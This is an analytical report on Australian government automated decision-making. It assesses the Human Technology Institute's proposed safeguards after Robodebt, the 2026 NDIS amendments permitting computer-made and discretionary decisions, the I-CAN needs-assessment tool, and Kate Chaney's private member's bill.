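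The public would also get a central register of automated systems and, where possible, their business rules and algorithms. Agencies have objected that people could use this information to game the system. HTI accepted that some fraud-detection rules should stay secret, but wanted agencies to record evidence for the risk and let oversight bodies question it. Agencies would still have to publish the system's purpose, the types of personal data it used, a summary of its risks and its test results. The objection is much weaker for rules that calculate a payment. Knowing that Centrelink averaged annual income would have helped people dispute a false debt, but not hide real earnings.

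The amount of human oversight would depend on the decision. HTI thought a program could check simple criteria such as age or location, but should never refuse a visa without a human involved. Even fully automated decisions would have a responsible official, and staff might check a small sample of them. Officials would generally be able to replace a wrong decision with a correct one.

HTI used three cases to argue for further protection against errors:

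- **Tax office letters.** The ATO sent up to 200,000 automated letters about old, "on-hold" tax debts without explaining how the debts had arisen. Many were too old for people to still have the records needed to contest them. HTI dates the letters to 2024 in both submissions, but the news reports it cites, including one about the ATO's apology, are from November 2023.
- **Refugee payments.** In 2022, community organisations began reporting that refugees had lost a last-resort welfare payment without notice. Services Australia's system stopped payments on the original expiry date of a visa, although the visa remained valid while a renewal was pending. Some people could not afford food or medicine, and they had to reapply after the agency discovered the mistake.
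- **Child support.** System errors affected up to 47,488 child support assessments. Services Australia planned to tell only two-thirds of those affected, an approach the Commonwealth Ombudsman rejected in 2023.

HTI presents these cases as a continuation of Robodebt's pattern, but they call for different remedies. Better reasons would have helped the people who got tax letters. The refugees needed the agency to test its system against migration law before relying on it, and the parents needed to be told about the errors. HTI proposed legal duties to monitor systems for errors and to notify everyone affected.

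HTI also proposed that people should not be "held responsible" for errors that an automated system materially caused, or for incorrect information that the government gave them. This might have helped Pintarich more than a new definition of "decision", since he borrowed money in reliance on the ATO's letter. But HTI did not say whether the rule would only prevent penalties or would also let people keep money paid by mistake. The difference could be expensive, since an audit cited by Brennan and colleagues estimated $3.67 billion in age pension overpayments over three years, alongside $1.33 billion in underpayments. HTI doesn't say how much of either the computer system caused. In child support, the rule could not settle who should bear the loss, because an error in one parent's favour may leave the other out of pocket.

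HTI argued that internal review should be easy to access and that a tribunal should be able to review an automated decision whenever it could review the same decision made by a human. Yet by HTI's own figures, the tribunal reviewed only five in every 10,000 Robodebts. That supports Carney's broader criticism that legal safeguards do not address the structural causes of these failures. *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform*, from another participant, similarly argued that the department had focused too much on legislation and neglected enforcement and systemic problems.

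HTI's proposals partly address this criticism. Agencies would have to record complaints and make the data available to oversight bodies. HTI also wanted more money for legal aid and for the tribunal system, which now has a panel for cases that raise systemic issues. It acknowledged that staff have little power to interrupt an automated process when managers reward efficiency above all, and called for a change of culture. But no rule in the submission would stop a government from committing to large welfare savings before anyone had checked whether the debts were real.

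### The AI guardrails, and what AI rules would miss

HTI expected the ADM framework to work alongside "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI, which the industry department had proposed in September 2024 for both government and business. The two would share definitions and a single assurance process. But the guardrails did not become law. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose instead to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators. That weakened HTI's answer on compliance costs, because there was no second set of mandatory checks to combine with those in the ADM framework.

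Guardrails for AI would have missed a scheme like Robodebt, and HTI does not attribute any of its three error cases to machine learning. The Department of Finance's *Statement from Data and Digital Ministers* introduces a national framework for assuring AI in government, based on Australia's AI ethics principles. That framework would also miss a scheme like Robodebt.

HTI also wanted the framework to include any of the outstanding privacy reforms that Parliament had not passed by then, and to limit how long agencies keep data. The department that ran Robodebt had stopped destroying matched tax data in 2012, in breach of the applicable protocols. On 31 August 2026 the government released draft privacy legislation that includes the fair and reasonable test, according to *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's portfolio, 2026).

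Progress on the ADM framework has been slower. The Attorney-General's Department released a summary of the consultation responses in August 2025, but said it was still "considering" a framework. In May 2026 Brennan and colleagues complained, incorrectly, that the government had published nothing about the framework since the consultation. Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the framework was among the government's AI safety priorities. Yet in September The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that the government had still not committed to introducing transparency or safeguards. Both reports could be accurate if the government had agreed to work on a framework without deciding what it would require.

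Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney (2026) described it as setting "one standard for the whole of government", with human override for high-risk decisions, a fast right to review and transparency about where agencies use automation.

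## What happened when Parliament widened automation in disability support in 2026?

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for supports such as personal care, therapy and wheelchairs. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) runs the scheme, which had 774,456 participants in March 2026. On 14 May the government introduced the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026 to slow the scheme's growth. The budget that week projected that the reforms would reduce spending growth by $37.8 billion over four years, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). The bill also let computers make decisions that the NDIS Act gives to the agency's chief executive (CEO), including some that involve discretion.

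HTI criticised those clauses in a submission to a Senate inquiry on 29 May. Santow and Sacher called them a "Trojan horse" in an article that UTS (2026) published on 15 June. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, and the government's summaries of the amendments list only one change to the automation clauses.

### What the clauses allow

Section 59B lets the CEO arrange for a computer program to make a decision, or part of one, under any provision on an approved list. The bill put four sections of the Act on that list. Section 33 covers the contents of participants' plans under the existing planning system, while sections 45, 45A and 45C cover the payment of claims. Section 59C(2) lets the Minister add any other provision of the Act or its rules by legislative instrument, which Parliament can disallow. If the provision involves discretion or judgment, the Minister must first be satisfied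 that adding it is appropriate.

Section 59B(4) extends the CEO's power to decisions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. A computer can make these only under a "standard operating procedure instrument", which works like a decision tree. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) gives an example in which the answer is always yes if circumstance A, B, C or D exists and always no if E, F, G or H exists, and any other case goes to a person. The CEO must be satisfied that each circumstance is objective enough for a program to detect, and that the outcome is consistent with how the CEO would decide.

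If a computer's decision is wrong, s 59B(7) lets the CEO replace it with the "correct or preferable" one, backdated as far as the original decision. Section 202(2A) stops the CEO from delegating this power or any other power over automation. These are the only CEO powers that the Act expressly says cannot be delegated.

### Why the government wanted them

Parliament widened automation mainly because of the volume of claims. The NDIA processes more than 660,000 a day, many of them already with the help of computers, and the department said staff could not handle that number manually. The department also wanted clear legal authority for what the agency was doing. *Panel to probe NDIS as scheme hit with sweeping reforms*, in Campaspe News, quotes a defence of the bill that automating basic functions would "free up our highly qualified public servants" to deal with people.

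The case for including discretion is stronger than it first sounds, because the Act often describes routine checks as if they were judgments. For example, the NDIA can pay a claim only if the CEO is "satisfied" that the person lodged it in time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, but the check only compares two dates. In *Pintarich*, two judges held that a decision generally requires a mental process, so an agency would have good reason to want a clause like s 59B(4).

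The bill also dealt with HTI's worry about *Pintarich*. Section 59B(5) treats a computer's action "for all purposes" as the CEO's action, so the NDIA could not avoid a court challenge by arguing that nobody had made a decision. HTI had asked for such a rule across government in 2025, but it did not credit the bill for including one in its 2026 submission.

HTI replied that the decision trees were too weak a limit. The CEO writes them, and Parliament cannot disallow them. The CEO must take reasonable steps to ensure that computers make only decisions the CEO could validly make, but under s 59E(3) failing to do so does not invalidate the decisions. HTI wanted the Act itself to specify which objective parts of a decision a computer could handle.

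The limit's strength depends on how honestly the CEO applies the word "always". Suppose officials normally refuse equipment above a certain price but make exceptions for people with unusual needs. A computer can easily check the price, but the CEO could not properly certify that requests above it are always refused. An agency under pressure to save money might certify it anyway, and a participant would then have to challenge the decision.

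HTI wrote that, to its knowledge, no Australian law had explicitly authorised automated discretion before. That may be right, but some older laws are less strict. The social security provision, for example, simply allows computers to make decisions, without requiring a decision tree. The NDIS clauses are more explicit about discretion but, on paper, more restrictive.

### Did the bill remove internal review?

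HTI did not oppose all automation in the NDIS. Brennan and colleagues set three conditions for it: a robust legal and governance framework, systems and human supervisors that together produce reliable decisions, and appeal routes that are accessible and fix mistakes. They had "grave concerns" that the bill met none of these. Their most specific argument was about appeals, and ran roughly as follows:

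1. The law treats a computer's decision as the CEO's own.
2. Only the CEO can substitute a different decision, because s 202(2A) forbids delegation.
3. Section 100(5A) of the existing Act stops decision-makers from personally reviewing decisions they were involved in making.
4. The CEO therefore cannot review the computer's decision, and nobody else can correct it.

The submission described a limit on internal review as the "apparent effect" and asked for clarification. Two weeks later, the UTS article said without qualification that the bill "removes this regular form of internal review for automated decisions".

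The argument has two weaknesses. First, HTI did not mention s 59B(6), which provides that s 100(5A) does not prevent the CEO from personally reviewing a computer's decision. This subsection was probably in the original bill, because the subsections on either side of it kept the numbers HTI had cited in May, whereas a later addition elsewhere became s 59D(5A). Second, the argument treats substitution and internal review as the same power. The ban on delegation covers the CEO's automation powers, but internal review comes from a different part of the Act, so other staff can probably still carry it out. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing stated that substitution "is not an alternative to merits review" and that existing review rights continue.

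HTI's criticism of the correction power itself was stronger. The CEO does not have to consider a request to use the power, and the Act sets out no process for making one. If computers decided all 660,000 daily claims and got one in every thousand wrong, one person would have 660 mistakes a day to correct. People whose claims were refused for exceeding the price limit could avoid the problem by lodging them again. But some automated actions carry no right of merits review, and the government confirmed that the bill did not create one. In those cases, a person can complain to the agency, and the CEO may choose to correct the mistake.

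In its memorandum, the government doesn't really answer HTI's proposal to let ordinary officers make corrections. It says the ban on delegation makes the CEO accountable for automation. Accountability is a good reason to let only the CEO decide whether to automate, but it does little to justify stopping a trained officer from fixing a wrongly rejected claim.

### One participant's path to the tribunal

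HTI was also worried about a new way of assessing people's support needs, announced by the government in September 2025, which uses a tool called I-CAN version 6. Suppose a man with cerebral palsy has seizures at night and needs someone awake in the house. An accredited assessor uses the tool to interview him. The tool measures his needs without reference to particular NDIS supports, so a separate "budget method" has to turn the result into funding.

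In the model that Brennan and colleagues described from press reports, an assessor who thought a plan overlooked a participant's needs at night could not change it. She could only request another assessment with different inputs. Under the previous model, staff could amend the plan themselves.

The man might then appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The tribunal has been able to change an NDIS plan directly, so it could have added the night support. But government consultation material from January 2026 described the needs assessment as "an input into the decision to approve a plan", which people could not challenge separately. HTI, citing the Law Council of Australia, concluded that the tribunal would only be able to order another assessment, so the man could win his case and still get the same result from the same tool.

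An NDIA spokesperson had said that I-CAN was "not an automated system" because trained people would conduct the assessments. HTI called it "the very definition of an ADM system". I-CAN does fit HTI's definition, which includes any tool that materially shapes a decision, and it does much more than help the assessor if she cannot change the result.

But the bill's automation clauses would not cause the man's problem. The department deliberately left the sections on new planning, 32K and 32L, off the list of provisions that computers could apply, because it had not settled how the process would work. It still expected computers at least to help officials with complex calculations. According to a note in the bill, a program that only assists a decision-maker generally needs no special authority. The tool could therefore shape the man's funding without a published decision tree or a notice telling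 him that a computer was involved. HTI asked for safeguards that would also cover this kind of use.

The UTS article claimed that the bill would let computers decide "a person's support needs and access to NDIS funding". For the new planning system, that would be true only if the Minister later added the relevant sections. The claim is better supported for existing plans, because the bill lists the whole of section 33. However, the department said it wanted only to sort supports into groups.

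The new system was due to start in mid-2026, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) gives a start date of 1 April 2027. The rules on appeals could therefore still change. The digest quotes the researcher Georgia van Toorn, who welcomed assessment based on need but wanted the algorithm, its classification rules and its training data open to scrutiny.

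### How strong was HTI's evidence?

The closest parallel to I-CAN is the integrated assessment tool, which determines funding packages for older Australians who need aged care. By March 2026, people had made 834 requests for review, and demand for advocacy services had risen by 50 per cent since the tool was introduced. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating. These figures show that people were unhappy with the system, but not how often the tool was wrong, because Brennan and colleagues did not say how many assessments it had made or how many of the requests succeeded. The stronger evidence of a problem is that human assessors had to accept the tool's results, so any mistake they noticed would stand until someone asked for a review.

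HTI's other examples of failed automation, which included the tax office's debt letters, are less relevant to discretion. The Ombudsman's report on the jobseeker compliance system, which had unlawfully cancelled people's payments, is subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". That describes a failure to update software, which could happen with even the simplest rule. The 2026 budget listed the compliance system as an "unquantifiable liability", so the government did not know what the mistakes would cost. The age pension audit, which estimated billions of dollars in wrong payments between July 2021 and June 2024, concerned a system that calculates fortnightly rates, and HTI generally considers rule-based calculation suitable for automation. The audit is therefore better evidence for testing systems than for leaving judgments to people.

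HTI also pointed out that new tribunal cases against the NDIA rose by 77 per cent in 2024–25, and that the decision changed in 73 per cent of cases. The 73 per cent can't be taken as the error rate for all NDIA decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and the energy or legal help to pursue it. It also leaves out people who received equally bad decisions but gave up.

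The figure still supports HTI's main point in citing it, that the tribunal matters. If appeals often lead to a different plan, removing the tribunal's power to rewrite plans would be a real loss. But these appeals came before the new assessment model, when staff still had discretion over plans. The figure therefore supports independent review of decisions, whoever makes them, and gives little reason to think that staff discretion at the first stage is reliable.

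### What changed before the bill passed

The Senate inquiry was first due to report on 16 June. The Greens tried unsuccessfully to move the date to 6 August, but the Senate later extended the inquiry to 14 August. On 1 July, the House of Representatives made the only change to the automation clauses. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the change requires the CEO to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start.

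The August memorandum states more precisely that the new s 59D(5A) applies to the decision trees for discretionary decisions, and that the CEO must publish a proposed tree seven days before making it. It does not mention any duty to invite or respond to comments. It attributes the amendment to "concerns raised during the Inquiry" about transparency, without naming HTI or anyone else. HTI had asked for the release of business rules and operating procedures, but not for a week's notice.

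Publishing the decision trees is useful because a disability advocate could read one and spot a bad rule before it affected anyone. But a tree can cover only the discretionary parts of a decision, so a fixed calculation, such as Robodebt's averaging, might never appear in it.

The table compares HTI's eight recommendations with the law as passed. It is based on the August memorandum, which covers the House amendments, and the department's summary of the Senate amendments of 18 August. That summary lists no amendments on automation.

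| What HTI asked for in May | What the law did in August |
|---|---|
| A general law on government ADM | Not part of this bill |
| Provisions that specify the decisions, the responsible officers and the safeguards, plus an audit of existing provisions | Lists four sections and makes the CEO responsible, but the Minister can add more; no audit |
| No automated discretion unless it clearly benefits the person | Still allows it, for refusals as well as approvals, under a decision tree |
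| No ministerial power to add provisions, or strict limits on it | The power remains, and the Minister can add discretionary decisions if satisfied that this is appropriate |
| Officers able to correct computer decisions | Only the CEO can substitute a decision |
| Guaranteed merits review, including for decisions that computers only influence | Keeps existing review rights but adds no new guarantee |
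| Human oversight, reasons, error notices, independent testing and outside supervision | Adds seven days' notice of decision trees, but does not require the rest in the form HTI wanted |
| Staff training, and consultation with staff before adopting systems | No such duty in the automation clauses |

Some safeguards were in the bill from the start. If the law already requires the NDIA to notify someone of a decision, the notice must disclose that a computer made it. The annual report must also list the kinds of computer decisions that the CEO found to be wrong. HTI welcomed the notice and transparency measures but pointed out that they don't explain a decision to the person affected. The department has promised testing and independent assurance, and the Minister can make particular checks compulsory, but the Act leaves most of the detail to the CEO.

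Two amendments outside the automation clauses may matter as much to participants. In the Senate, the government added rules for recovering debts. The NDIA must now tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a response, and then explain any decision to recover the money. HTI wanted a similar explanation for automated decisions in general, but this requirement applies only to debts. The House also required a review of the whole package in 2029 by someone with no connection to the NDIA or the department. The reviewer must examine how the package affects people's rights of review and appeal.

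The government seems to have changed its explanation of the clauses more than the clauses themselves. In May, HTI complained that every example of automation in the explanatory memorandum involved rejecting a claim. The August version includes automatic approval of cheap, routine equipment from a pre-approved list, the kind of automation HTI would accept.

The Governor-General signed the bill on 20 August (NDIS, 2026). The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force.

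### The aged-care reversal and Chaney's bill

The government did allow some human override in aged care. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), staff could not override an algorithm's funding decisions for "the best part of a year", until a "Senate revolt" forced a change. She complained that the change applied only to "clearly incorrect" results, and only in aged care. An assessor who thought a result was defensible but too low for a particular person might still have to accept it. Even so, the change let aged-care staff correct the algorithm's results, whereas the NDIS Act reserves that power for the CEO.

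Chaney used the episode to argue for a general law, which the government had still not committed to. Her private member's bill included rules on human override, review and disclosure that would cover much of what HTI had sought for the NDIS, although HTI also wanted a general rule against automating discretionary decisions.

The bill grew out of Chaney's policy paper of March 2026, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, for which she consulted legal experts, advocates and more than 760 people in her electorate of Curtin. More than 80 per cent of those she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them, and nearly 80 per cent wanted mandatory rules. People who answer an MP's survey on automation may be more worried about it than most, so these figures are a poor guide to national opinion. Chaney also said the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended a legislated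 framework, but it had recommended only that the government consider one. The government holds a majority in the House of Representatives, so her bill cannot pass there without its support.
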